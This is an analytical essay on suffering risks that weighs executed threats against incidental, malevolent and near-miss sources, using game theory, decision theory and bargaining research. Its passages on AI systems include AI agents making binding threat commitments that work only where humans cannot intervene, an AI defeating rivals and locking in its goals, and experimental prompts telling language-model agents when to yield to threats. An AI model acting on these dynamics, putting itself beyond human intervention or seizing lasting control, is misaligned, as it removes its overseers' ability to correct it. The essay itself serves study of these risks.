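# How likely suffering from executed threats is, compared with other sources of astronomical suffering

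## What is being compared

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. The term comes from research on the long-term future, which has focused mostly on human extinction. S-risks mostly concern futures in which intelligent life, human or artificial, survives but things go very badly. Suffering on this scale is conceivable because civilisation may spread through space and may create digital minds in far greater numbers than any biological population, though philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer. People who hold a suffering-focused view, which gives reducing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods, worry most about these futures, but one can ask where the suffering would come from without holding that view.

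One proposed source of astronomical suffering is an executed threat, in which a powerful agent commits to creating suffering unless another agent gives in, the other refuses, and the first carries out the threat. Other proposed sources are more familiar. Suffering might be a by-product of something else, as in the production of cheap meat, or it might be caused by cruel or fanatical rulers, or by an AI system with an error in its goals.

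*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) defines an s-risk as one whose suffering would exceed today's total by several orders of magnitude. This excludes animal farming, even though people killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) instead requires the suffering to be significant compared with the future suffering one should expect and can do something about. Baumann's absolute threshold suits a comparison of sources better, because under the Center's relative one a source could stop qualifying merely because another turned out to be larger.

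An s-risk can also occur in a future that most people would call good. The Center's example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. The event is an s-risk even though it barely reduces humanity's potential.

### Kinds of source

Baumann sorts s-risks by mechanism. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to involve a lot of suffering, and the agents responsible either don't care or won't make sacrifices to avoid it. Agential s-risks arise when an agent causes harm on purpose. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. The standard example is the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals undergo, repeated across many planets. This comparison can leave out natural s-risks because Baumann finds them less worrying than the other two kinds, given that there is no sign that anything like wild animal suffering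 is common in the universe and little reason to expect a new natural source of astronomical size.

The agential class is troublesome because its cases have little in common except that an agent causes the suffering deliberately. Baumann includes sadism, tribal hatred and vengeance, and gives one sentence to threats that a party to an escalating conflict might make to force the other side to yield. DiGiovanni adds the near miss, in which designers give an AI system almost the right goals and the error makes it produce suffering rather than ignore it.

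These sources of suffering differ in what would make them stop. A malevolent actor, meaning one that values the suffering of others for its own sake, can get everything it demands and still continue. A retributive ruler stops when the guilty have suffered enough in the ruler's judgment. A near-miss system has nothing to negotiate about, because its goals lead it to produce the suffering. A threatener may have no interest in suffering itself. It stops if the target concedes, and if the target refuses, carrying out the threat uses up resources and brings no direct gain.

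DiGiovanni points out that a conflict of this sort leaves every party worse off after the fact, which makes it a bargaining failure, an outcome that all sides like less than some agreement they could have reached. This gives threateners a reason to avoid the outcome that sadists don't have, so one might expect executed threats to be rare. But an agent can carry out a threat without any desire to be cruel, so there are many more possible threateners than sadists.

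The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 overview of its research on multi-agent systems also distinguishes instrumental threats from intrinsic preferences to cause suffering. It describes how this distinction can blur. One explanation of spite in humans is that it evolved as a signal, because individuals who visibly want to hurt rivals, even when this also harms themselves, win more disputes. Similar pressures might act on AI systems that train against one another. An agent shaped this way would want to cause suffering for its own sake, even though the desire first arose because it was useful in conflicts. Agential s-risks include all of these cases, so the Center's judgement that several of them are among the largest s-risks in expectation doesn't establish how much of the expected suffering comes from threats.

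### What counts as a threat

A threat here is a commitment to do something the target disvalues unless the target concedes. It must be something the threatener would not otherwise do. The condition must concern the target's conduct and be meant to influence it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* give a counterexample that has the form of a threat but is not meant to influence the target's conduct: "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you."

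Suppose two powers, Red and Blue, share a star system. Blue cares about the welfare of sentient minds and Red does not. Red wants Blue's half, and threatens to build a billion minds and torment them unless Blue leaves. Red has no other use for the minds. If Blue stays and Red carries out the threat, the result is threat-driven suffering.

Now change the story a little at a time.

- Red offers to build Blue a shipyard for a price. If Blue declines, it is exactly where it would have been had Red never called. This is a trade.
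- Red already runs simulations that contain suffering minds, because they help its engineers, and tells Blue that the simulations will continue unless Blue supplies a cleaner method. Blue may feel just as much pressure as before. But Red would run them even if it had no means of contacting Blue, so this is a warning, and the suffering is incidental.
- Red gives up on talking and bombs Blue's habitats in order to seize them. The inhabitants suffer terribly, as a side effect of conquest. Nothing hangs on a concession. This is ordinary war damage, and it also belongs with incidental suffering.
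- Red has won, and torments Blue's captured leaders because it thinks they deserve it. No demand remains for anyone to meet. This is punishment, and the motive is retribution.

Punishment is the hardest source to distinguish from executed threats. If Red had announced beforehand that it would torment anyone who resisted, and would not otherwise have tormented them, the same torment would be an executed threat. Mistaken punishments belong in this category too. The Center's 2021 overview lists, among the causes of conflict, punishments for defections that one side wrongly thought it saw.

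Whether something counts as a threat depends mostly on the clause about what the threatener would otherwise do, which can be read in more than one way. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016), a study of duress in contract and constitutional law, gives the most precise reading. A threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have occurred in a world where nobody could make the threat. If the act would have occurred anyway, the message is a warning.

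Elhauge applies this test to a 2012 US Supreme Court decision about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Congress wanted the states to expand the programme. It proposed to withhold the new money from states that refused, and also to take away the money they already received. Congress did not want to abolish the existing programme, so taking away existing money made sense only as a way to put pressure on the states. That measure was contrived, and the Court struck it down. Withholding the new money was not contrived, because Congress had no reason to provide it without the expansion.

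Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much of the early work on threats, used a different starting point. He considered whether the harmful act would have been in the threatener's interest immediately before it spoke. Elhauge objects that a party can rig this test by taking on debts or commitments that make the act attractive before announcing it. Schelling's test would then classify the announcement as a warning. The objection is stronger for agents that can alter their own goals. Suppose Red rewrites itself to want to torment the billion minds, then demands something from Blue in return for refraining. Red would not have rewritten itself without the prospect of extracting something from Blue, so the suffering should still be counted as the result of a threat.

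Robert Nozick's account, which has shaped most of the philosophy of coercion since 1969, brings in morality as well. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry by Kiener, retells Nozick's best-known case. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, and one day promises to skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick considers it a threat because the slave would prefer the moral course of events to the usual one. That seems right as a judgment of the owner, but it would mislead as an account of where the suffering comes from. The beating was coming anyway and refusal adds nothing to it, so it belongs under cruelty rather than executed threats.

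The no-threat test also has some odd consequences. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Suppose the responder would accept any positive amount if they couldn't influence the offer, but commits to rejecting anything below half. Under the test, this commitment is a contrived threat, though most people would call it standing up for oneself. The definition is descriptive and doesn't assign blame. Mixed motives are also awkward to classify. If a sadist would have tormented a thousand minds for pleasure, but torments a million because Blue refused a demand, only the suffering of the additional 999,000 is threat-driven.

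A threat can easily be contrived without being a bluff. Elhauge defines credibility separately, as whether the threatener would carry out the act once the target has refused.

### Probability, severity and expectation

People who say that one source of suffering matters more than another may mean that it is more likely to occur, that it would be worse if it did, or that it contributes more to expected suffering. Expected suffering is the amount of suffering in each scenario multiplied by that scenario's probability, summed over all scenarios.

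A less likely source of suffering can account for more expected suffering. Suppose, using invented figures, that incidental suffering on an astronomical scale has a probability of 30% and would amount to one unit, while an executed threat has a probability of 0.3% and would amount to 200 units. The expected amounts are then 0.3 units for incidental suffering and 0.6 for the threat. The threat is a hundred times less likely but accounts for twice as much expected suffering.

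So people who worry about executed threats can accept that they are improbable, and DiGiovanni readily accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Sceptics can also accept that an executed threat would be appalling, because the expected amount of suffering depends on the probability too. If the probability in the example were 0.03% instead of 0.3%, the expected amount would fall to 0.06, a fifth of the incidental figure, and few people would claim to be able to tell those probabilities apart for an event of this kind. Readers who think it unwise to base decisions on very small probabilities will also rank the sources differently from readers who take expectations at face value, even if they agree on every number.

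Baumann warns of availability bias, the tendency to treat an example that comes readily to mind as more representative than it is, and a superintelligent extortionist is such an example. The Center's 2016 paper warns of the opposite error, that people underestimate how quickly unlikely possibilities add up. Ten independent scenarios with a 2% chance each give about an 18% chance that at least one occurs. This raises the probability of sources that can lead to suffering by many separate routes. The Center makes the point chiefly about powerful agents with no compassion, which would cause suffering if even one activity useful to them happened to involve it. Baumann adds that the scenarios described so far might be a small fraction of all s-risks, so a ranking of known sources could leave most of them out.

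### The decomposition

The figure for threats in the example can be broken into parts, which is useful because people disagree about different parts for different reasons. Expected threat-driven suffering is a product of five factors:

*expected suffering = C × M × X × R × S*

| Factor | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| C | chance that capable agents with conflicting values coexist | 30% |
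| M | chance, given C, that one of them threatens to create suffering | 20% |
| X | share of such threats that the threatener carries out | 5% |
| R | share of all available resources that goes into carrying them out | 2% |
| S | suffering per unit of resources, where by-product suffering counts as 1 | 1,000 |

The first three multiply to the 0.3% used above, and the last two give the severity. If the incidental scenario uses 10% of resources at an intensity of 1, then a scenario that uses 2% at an intensity of 1,000 is 200 times worse. Measured this way, S is the intensity ratio, or how much worse one unit of resources spent on deliberate harm is than one unit that causes suffering as a by-product. If two people disagree by a factor of ten about any one of the five, their answers will differ by a factor of ten.

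Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, which matters most for R and S, at the end of the chain. They describe executed threats, which may differ from threats in general. If targets concede to the worst threats and defy the milder ones, executed threats will be milder than average. M also requires a target that cares about suffering, because a threatener picks whatever its target minds most. The obvious threat against an agent that only wants to accumulate some material is to destroy that material.

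If agents threaten one another repeatedly, M becomes an expected number of threats and can exceed one. At an execution rate of 5%, twenty independent threats give a 64% chance that at least one is carried out, so a low X is less reassuring the longer the future is.

The rival sources fit the same scheme with fewer steps. For a cruel ruler, the factors are the chance that such a person gains lasting control, the resources that go into cruelty, and the suffering per unit of resources. For incidental suffering, they are the chance that indifferent agents hold power, the resources that go into activities with suffering as a side effect, and the suffering per unit. Neither source requires a demand, a refusal or a second party. The last difference matters most if a single AI system defeats its competitors and locks in its goals, which DiGiovanni treats as a real possibility. C then falls close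 to zero, because nobody remains who could withhold anything worth extorting. The same system could still run suffering minds because they were useful to it, serve a cruel ruler, or pursue a goal that contains a catastrophic error.

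## When threats are made and when they are carried out

Suppose several powerful agents with conflicting values do coexist. Optimists argue in four steps that if these agents are rational and understand one another, X, the share of threats they carry out, should be close to zero.

1. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat costs the threatener something and gains it nothing.
2. A rational agent doesn't pay for nothing, so it won't carry out the threat.
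3. A rational target can work this out and won't believe the threat, and a threatener that expects disbelief has no reason to make one.
4. If the threatener somehow does convince the target, the target gives in, and there is nothing left to carry out.

Each step holds for two agents that meet once, can't make binding commitments and know everything relevant about each other. It is less clear what happens when one of those conditions fails.

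### Binding oneself in advance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling treated it as part of what makes something a threat that the threatener commits to an act it would rather not perform when the time comes. But an agent that foresees its own reluctance can remove the choice in advance. A general burns the bridge behind his army so that it can't retreat. A negotiator publicly stakes her career on not giving way, or sends a delegate who has no authority to compromise. An agent that acts rationally whenever it has a choice can therefore still carry out its threat, because it has no choice left when the target refuses.

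Targets can do this too. In a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. But the robber has not committed himself to carrying out his threat. If he had taken a similar drug a minute earlier, he would have killed the children.

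Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. A state that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one somewhat more likely, and keep taking them until the other side backs down. This makes very large threats usable, because the threatener only has to accept a risk. It also means some threats will end in disaster even though neither side would have chosen it.

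Binding commitments may be easier for software than for people, because a program can run without giving anyone a chance to reconsider. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), developers might let AI agents make commitments so that they can trust one another, but the same ability would make the agents' threats credible. Ransomware would work better if the hacker could guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment. Coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if their owners could make credible threats with complicated conditions. Such commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, so anyone who wants to make one has a reason to give the AI control.

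A target that sees and believes a commitment to carry out a threat should concede. The threatener carries out the threat when the target doesn't notice the commitment, doubts it, or has already made an incompatible commitment, which becomes more likely if agents race to commit first.

### The chain store

Reputation can give a threatener a reason to follow through even if it can't bind itself to do so. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) imagined a chain with branches in 20 towns and one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop. If a competitor stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5 in that town. If it opens a shop, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

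The chain would like to deter competitors by threatening a price war. But in the twentieth and last town it has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market there whatever it has done before. Rasmusen's *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, explains that a reputation for fighting therefore has no value in the nineteenth town either, because everyone knows how the chain will treat the last competitor. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first, so the chain never fights and every competitor opens.

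This applies the optimist's argument twenty times. Selten found the result disturbing because it disagreed with how a sensible person would play, and he thought that explaining human behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality. Fighting is attractive because it could deter later competitors. The chain earns 40 if it shares every market, but 85 if three price wars deter the other 17 competitors from entering. Even if it fought eleven price wars, it would earn 45 if the last nine competitors then stayed out.

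In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that it can be rational for a chain store to fight competitors if they are slightly unsure what kind of company they face. If there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, an ordinary chain can gain by acting as though it did, and competitors that test it early may get a war. The result is somewhat fragile. In a variant where the chain can occasionally bind itself but competitors may misread the commitment, the reputation effects break down and the chain-store paradox returns.

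Whether threats of suffering are carried out therefore depends a lot on the audience. A power that expects to deal with hundreds of other civilisations has a reason to make an example of the first one that refuses. If only two powers remain and they are dividing everything once and for all, this motive disappears.

### How many refusals a threatener can afford

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that each player should treat a game like Selten's as its own decision problem, putting a subjective probability on every move the others might make. A threatener that reasons this way needs only three numbers. It demands something worth *d* to it, carrying out the threat would cost it *c*, and it believes that the target will concede with probability *p*. If it carries out every threat that a target refuses, threatening pays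 when

*p·d > (1 − p)·c*, or equivalently *p > c / (c + d)*.

With *c* = 1 and *d* = 9, the threshold is 10%, so the threatener gains overall even if almost 90% of its targets refuse and it carries out every one of those threats. If *c* = 9 and *d* = 1, more than 90% of targets must concede for the threatener to gain overall. In the earlier example, Red wants Blue's half of a star system. If tormenting the minds would use up 2% of the system's resources, Red's threshold is 2/52, or just under 4%.

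So a rational threatener may carry out most of its threats, if it loses little by doing so compared with what it demands. Retaliation would increase *c*, and so would the loss of a fair deal the two sides might otherwise have made. A reputation that helps with later victims reduces *c*, as in the chain store's first few towns. It could even make *c* negative, in which case the threatener expects to gain from making threats at any *p*.

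The formula leaves out bluffing. If the threatener follows through on only a fraction *q* of refusals, its expected loss per refusal falls to *q·c*, but targets that expect bluffing have more reason to refuse. X then equals (1 − *p*)·*q*. The invented 5% for X in the decomposition could mean that 90% of targets concede and threateners carry out half of the remaining threats, or that 90% of targets refuse and nearly all threateners are bluffing.

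The concession rate also affects M, the chance that anyone makes a threat. If threateners know that every target refuses, they make no threats, because they would lose *c* on each one and gain nothing. If every target concedes, threateners make many threats and never need to execute one. Threats can still do harm in this second case. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether groups with different values could reach a good future by trading, points out that people with good values may be less willing than others to make threats. These people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever executed a threat.

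Executed threats become common when targets concede some of the time, rather than almost always or almost never. Suppose potential threateners differ in what they demand and what they stand to lose, so that the lowest chance of concession at which they would make a threat is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If targets concede with probability *p*, a share *p* of potential threateners will find a threat worth making, and targets will refuse a share 1 − *p* of those threats.

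| Chance that a target concedes | Potential threateners that make a threat | Potential threateners that execute one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If nearly all targets give in, a little more resistance causes threats to be carried out more often. Executions become rare again only when nearly all targets refuse. If every threatener had *c* = 1 and *d* = 9, executions would increase until 90% of targets refused, and stop altogether beyond that point.

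These figures assume that threateners can't tell in advance which targets will refuse. If half of all targets always concede, half always refuse, and threateners can tell them apart, they will threaten only those that concede and never have to carry out a threat.

### Refusing on principle

Advocates of refusal hope for the outcome in the last row of the table, where no threats are made or carried out. The best-known advocates are the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent acts as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure makes a difference, including in the forecasts of anyone trying to predict it. Under updateless decision theory, which is closely related, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in.

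*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, which is about the style of reasoning popular on the online forum LessWrong, gives an example of blackmail. A near-perfect predictor called Omega threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. Once the threat has been made, paying may be the lesser evil. But if Omega threatens only people it expects to pay, it will hardly ever threaten someone whose policy is to refuse.

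*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Yudkowsky makes the general case by comparing a rational agent with a rock. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock, because a rock can't give in. A rational agent can easily behave like a rock, so it should never do worse than one, unless it meets somebody who will accept a loss to punish its way of making decisions.

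Yudkowsky's example adds a third option to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The third option is a nuclear button that makes both players lose 100. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. One could then threaten to press the button unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect itself. This threat would be pointless against a rock, which cannot respond. But a program benefits from being able to respond to an offer of mutual cooperation. Yudkowsky concludes that it should have this ability and lack the ability to give in to the threat.

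Advocates of refusal also think that many would-be threateners misunderstand what they would have to do. To influence a committed refuser, a threatener would have to know that the threat will fail and still be ready to accept the losses from carrying it out, rather than go ahead because it might work.

Most academic philosophers have not been persuaded by functional decision theory. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on it for a philosophy journal and published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. The report explains why he thinks their account is wrong and why it has struggled to gain support in the field. A common objection to this kind of theory is that once someone has been threatened, refusing can't prevent the threat and only brings on the harm.

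The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni notes that an agent with a conventional decision theory can commit beforehand to any policy it expects to benefit from. It could commit to refusing threats without changing its view of what rationality requires. The two theories then differ only over threats the agent didn't prepare for.

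A softer version of the policy lets the target give in sometimes. In Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), which develops an idea of Yudkowsky's, the target gives in just rarely enough that the threatener would have done better by proposing a fair deal. In an ultimatum game over $10, the fair split is $5 each. If the proposer offers only $4 and would keep $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5.

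Samin also applies the rule to chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. He supposes that a fair arrangement is worth 2 to each driver, making the other driver swerve is worth 5, and a crash is worth -100. Under the rule, the target swerves 97% of the time against a driver who has committed to going straight. That driver can expect 1.85 on average, less than the 2 from a fair arrangement.

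This is the threshold model from the target's side. The player who tries to keep $6 gains $1 over the fair deal if the attempt succeeds and loses $5 if it fails, so the threshold is 5/6. The driver who won't swerve gains 3 or loses 102, so the threshold is just above 97%. In both games, Samin's target concedes with a probability just below the threshold.

How often the target can safely give way therefore depends on how much carrying out the threat would harm the threatener. In Chicken, a crash would be ruinous for the threatener, so the target can nearly always swerve. If *c* = 1 and *d* = 9, the same rule has the target refuse more than 90% of the time. Samin recommends always refusing when the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. If creating suffering does the threatener little harm, the softer policy is almost the same as always refusing, and a threatener that misjudges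 its target will usually have a threat to carry out.

### Whether threateners know and believe the policy

A policy of refusal deters only those who know about it and believe it. Suppose Omega predicts with 99% accuracy whether someone will pay, demands $100 from everyone it expects to pay, and always carries out its threat if they refuse. Someone who always pays loses $99 on average. Someone who always refuses is threatened by mistake 1% of the time, so refusing is better if carrying out the threat would do less than $9,900 of harm. If Omega is right 90% of the time, the limit falls to $900. With accuracy *a*, refusal is better when the harm is less than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the cost of conceding.

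That condition is hard to meet for threats of astronomical suffering. A target that considers the threatened suffering a thousand times worse than conceding would need threateners to predict it correctly about 99.9% of the time. This calculation covers only one threatener, and the required accuracy would be lower if refusing also discouraged others. Agents that can inspect each other's programs might be this accurate. It is harder to see how threateners could be if they can't inspect the target, since even targets that would give in have a reason to look resolute.

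Agents that want the benefits of refusing threats also have a reason to adopt that policy early. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes the advantage of being known as updateless when others are racing to make commitments. It warns that early AI systems might rush into a crude version of updatelessness that handles possibilities they had not yet thought of badly.

AI agents may also give in to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies surrogate goals, which are harmless extra goals meant to draw threats away from what an agent really cares about. Its prompts for language-model agents include an instruction to always give in if a threat is likely enough to be real and ignoring it would be overwhelmingly worse for the user than meeting the demand. They also include an instruction never to give in to empty or trivial threats, such as a restaurant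 customer's threat to destroy his meal unless he is paid $10,000.

This is a sensible response to one isolated threat. But a threatener that knew the instructions could get what it wanted by making its threats more severe and more credible. The prompts come from an experiment, so they are weak evidence about commercial systems, but they show that it can seem natural to instruct an agent to do the opposite of what Yudkowsky recommends.

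### Threateners that don't respond to the policy

Yudkowsky makes an exception for agents that will accept a loss to punish a particular way of making decisions. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* tests this exception with a threatener that presses the nuclear button against the occasional rock, so that its other victims remain convinced that surrender is their best option. The threatener loses 100 each time and considers the loss worthwhile, like the chain store that starts a price war in the first town. It has in effect become a rock too, and its targets now have to decide whether to behave like rocks towards it.

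DiGiovanni argues that committing to fair demands, and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are, prevents conflict if the other side chooses its policy in response. But the target deliberately avoids choosing its own policy in response to the threatener, because that would make it exploitable. The threatener may reason the same way and make an unconditional demand, expecting many agents to comply. The policy would also work if practically every powerful agent adopted it. DiGiovanni doubts that they will, because agents that accept the same decision theory may still model the situation differently or expect different kinds of opponent.

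He expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. But he thinks the argument for refusal doesn't justify the confidence people place in it. Someone from the Center on Long-Term Risk made a similar point in a reply to Samin's essay, conceding that targets might have an edge because they can cooperate with one another, but adding that other differences between the two roles might favour threateners.

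Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes updateless agents as sometimes being afraid to learn things, in case the knowledge makes them exploitable. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that a rational agent should never fear knowledge unless somebody punishes it for what it has learned, and that anyone who did so would lose by it. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, but it still has to decide in advance which facts will influence its actions. If it lets a rival's commitment influence it, it can avoid some disasters, but the rival can also exploit it. The best compromise depends on what the agent believed at the start, so two updateless agents with different beliefs may adopt policies that conflict.

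Even a few unresponsive threateners would change the last row of the table. If one potential threatener in a hundred makes and executes threats whatever its targets do, 1% of potential threateners still execute a threat under universal refusal. That is far below the 25% in the middle row, but it equals the product of the invented values for M and X in the decomposition (20% and 5%). Someone who favors refusal could therefore accept those values and still recommend it.

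There is little evidence on how many such threateners to expect. These exchanges consist of arguments and toy games, many of them in forum comments. Forethought describes the public writing on threats as very limited. One reason it may stay limited, according to Forethought, is that researchers hesitate to circulate their work because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

### Threats and hard bargains

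An agent that refuses all threats must be able to recognise them. A reader of Samin's essay warned that people who ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" will fare badly. Samin agreed, but said the bank isn't making a threat, because repossessing the house is in its interest anyway. Elhauge draws a similar distinction between a contrived threat and a warning.

The answer gives threateners a reason to resemble the bank. If bandits would happily kill a farmer for his crops, they offer him a better alternative by asking for half, so every bandit has a reason to seem willing to kill. Another reader of Samin's essay argued that nobody thinks a driver irrational for swerving to avoid a rolling boulder, so agents have an incentive to pass themselves off as boulders. A company can do something similar by using customer-service staff who have no authority to settle a complaint.

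Samin replies that drivers should swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders that somebody sent to influence them. That seems right in principle, but the target has to know where the boulder came from. If Red says its engineers need simulations full of suffering minds, Blue has to work out whether Red would have run them anyway, and Red may control most of the evidence. If Blue mistakes a contrived threat for a warning, it rewards extortion, but if it dismisses a real warning as a threat, it turns down a deal that could have prevented the suffering.

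Two agents can also end up in conflict without either intending a threat. Suppose a player believes it deserves $6 of the $10 and offers $4. Under Samin's rule, the other player rejects the offer slightly more than one time in six. If the first player has a very different idea of fairness and offers $1, the rejection rate rises to about 44%. One reader worried that in real negotiations, which involve many issues at once, the losses might be almost as bad as those from never giving in.

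Deterrence is also awkward for the policy. A promise to retaliate against attackers is a threat under the definition used here, because it is a commitment to do something costly in order to influence others. An agent that refused all threats would therefore not be deterred by it. Samin partly accepts this, writing that punishment that exists only to prevent an act would not work on smarter agents. A reader objected that the state has a reason to punish offenders anyway, as an example to others, and that a smart citizen should take this into account.

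A legal system that banned extortion between powerful agents would also have to distinguish threats from hard bargains, and it would need a way to enforce its judgments. Forethought considers it an open question whether all the parties would agree to such a system, and whether it would be stable if they did.

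## Whether very capable agents would still fail to reach agreement

The optimist's argument about threats resembles an older argument about war. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so they should settle beforehand, yet states keep fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, tried to explain this without assuming that leaders are irrational or that other people bear the harm of their wars. If irrationality were the only cause of war, one could expect much more capable agents to avoid nearly all wars, but causes that also affect rational agents might persist even if agents became much more capable.

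### Why rational agents fight

In Fearon's example, two states can either divide $100 between them or each pay $20 to fight a war that gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B the shares *a* and *b* of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This bargaining range widens as war gets more expensive. It exists as long as neither side likes gambling, the prize is divisible and both accept that there is one true value of *p*.

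If each state were certain of winning, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy both. But Fearon doesn't think disagreement is enough to explain war. Rational agents with the same information should make the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, find the bargaining range and avoid the war, so something must be preventing them from doing this.

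Very capable agents can still fail to reach agreement because each side also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to mislead the other. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing how much war would cost B. There is an 80% chance that it would cost B $20, in which case B would settle for $30, and a 20% chance that it would cost B only $5, in which case B would hold out for $45. If A demands $55, B always accepts. If A demands $70, it has an 80% chance of getting $70 and a 20% chance of a war that is worth $30 to A, for an average of $62. So A demands $70 and accepts a 20% chance of a war that both sides could have avoided.

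B can't prevent this by announcing that it is the tougher kind of opponent, because it would say the same if it weren't. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected bluster from St Petersburg and paid little attention. A state can make its warnings more believable by mobilising troops, but this works partly because it creates a real risk of war.

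States may also need to keep their advantages secret. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan might have won concessions by showing the Russians why they were wrong, but revealing how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

Fearon's other main explanation, the commitment problem, doesn't require any secrets. Suppose A and B divide $100 every year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. War costs each side $20. Each has an even chance of winning now, but A's chance will rise to 90% next year. Both would prefer an even split for the whole period, worth $500 to each, to a war now, worth $480. Next year, however, A could force B to accept $70 for the remaining nine years, since B would expect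 no more from fighting. Even if A gave B all of this year's $100, B would end up with only $170, so B attacks now to avoid the later settlement, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

A large advantage from striking first can also rule out peace. If whichever side attacks first wins 75% of the time, each side needs more than $55 of the $100 to prefer not attacking, so no split can satisfy both.

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Fearon finds this a less convincing explanation for failure to agree, because the parties could make side payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that the problem is really one of commitment, because the loser of a lottery can still choose to fight unless something binds them to the result.

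These causes apply to threats of suffering too. In the earlier example, Red doesn't know how much Blue would give up to protect the billion minds, so it may demand too much. Blue doesn't know whether Red is bluffing. If Red can't bind itself to leave Blue alone afterwards, Blue gains little by conceding half a star system, which would make Red stronger when it returns.

### What the best negotiating procedure can do

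In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied whether a well-designed procedure could overcome the problem of private information. They considered a seller with one object and one potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only how likely the other is to value it at any given amount. An ideal procedure would transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

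They proved that no procedure can do this while also meeting three requirements:

- Each party does best by reporting its valuation truthfully, if it expects the other to do the same.
- Neither party, whatever its valuation, expects to do worse than if it had stayed away.
- No outsider subsidises the deal.

The theorem assumes that the buyer's and seller's valuations are independent, that their possible ranges overlap, and that each can fall anywhere in its range. The buyer gains by understating how much the object is worth to them, and the seller gains by overstating it. A procedure therefore has to reward both for honesty, but the trades don't produce enough value to cover the rewards.

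If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure transfers the object only when the buyer values it at least 0.25 more than the seller. In one such procedure, both parties name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade. In total, 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades fail, but these are the trades with the least to gain, so the parties lose only about 16% of the possible benefit.

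The theorem depends on its assumptions, so it does not prove that even superintelligent agents must sometimes fail to agree. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with no values in between. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to the parties however much they have, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade is sometimes possible without this assumption. A textbook chapter, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, notes that the result can also fail when the parties trade continuous quantities instead of a single object. Powers dividing up a star system would be trading continuous quantities.

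Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't imply that the losses are large. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that private information destroys at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

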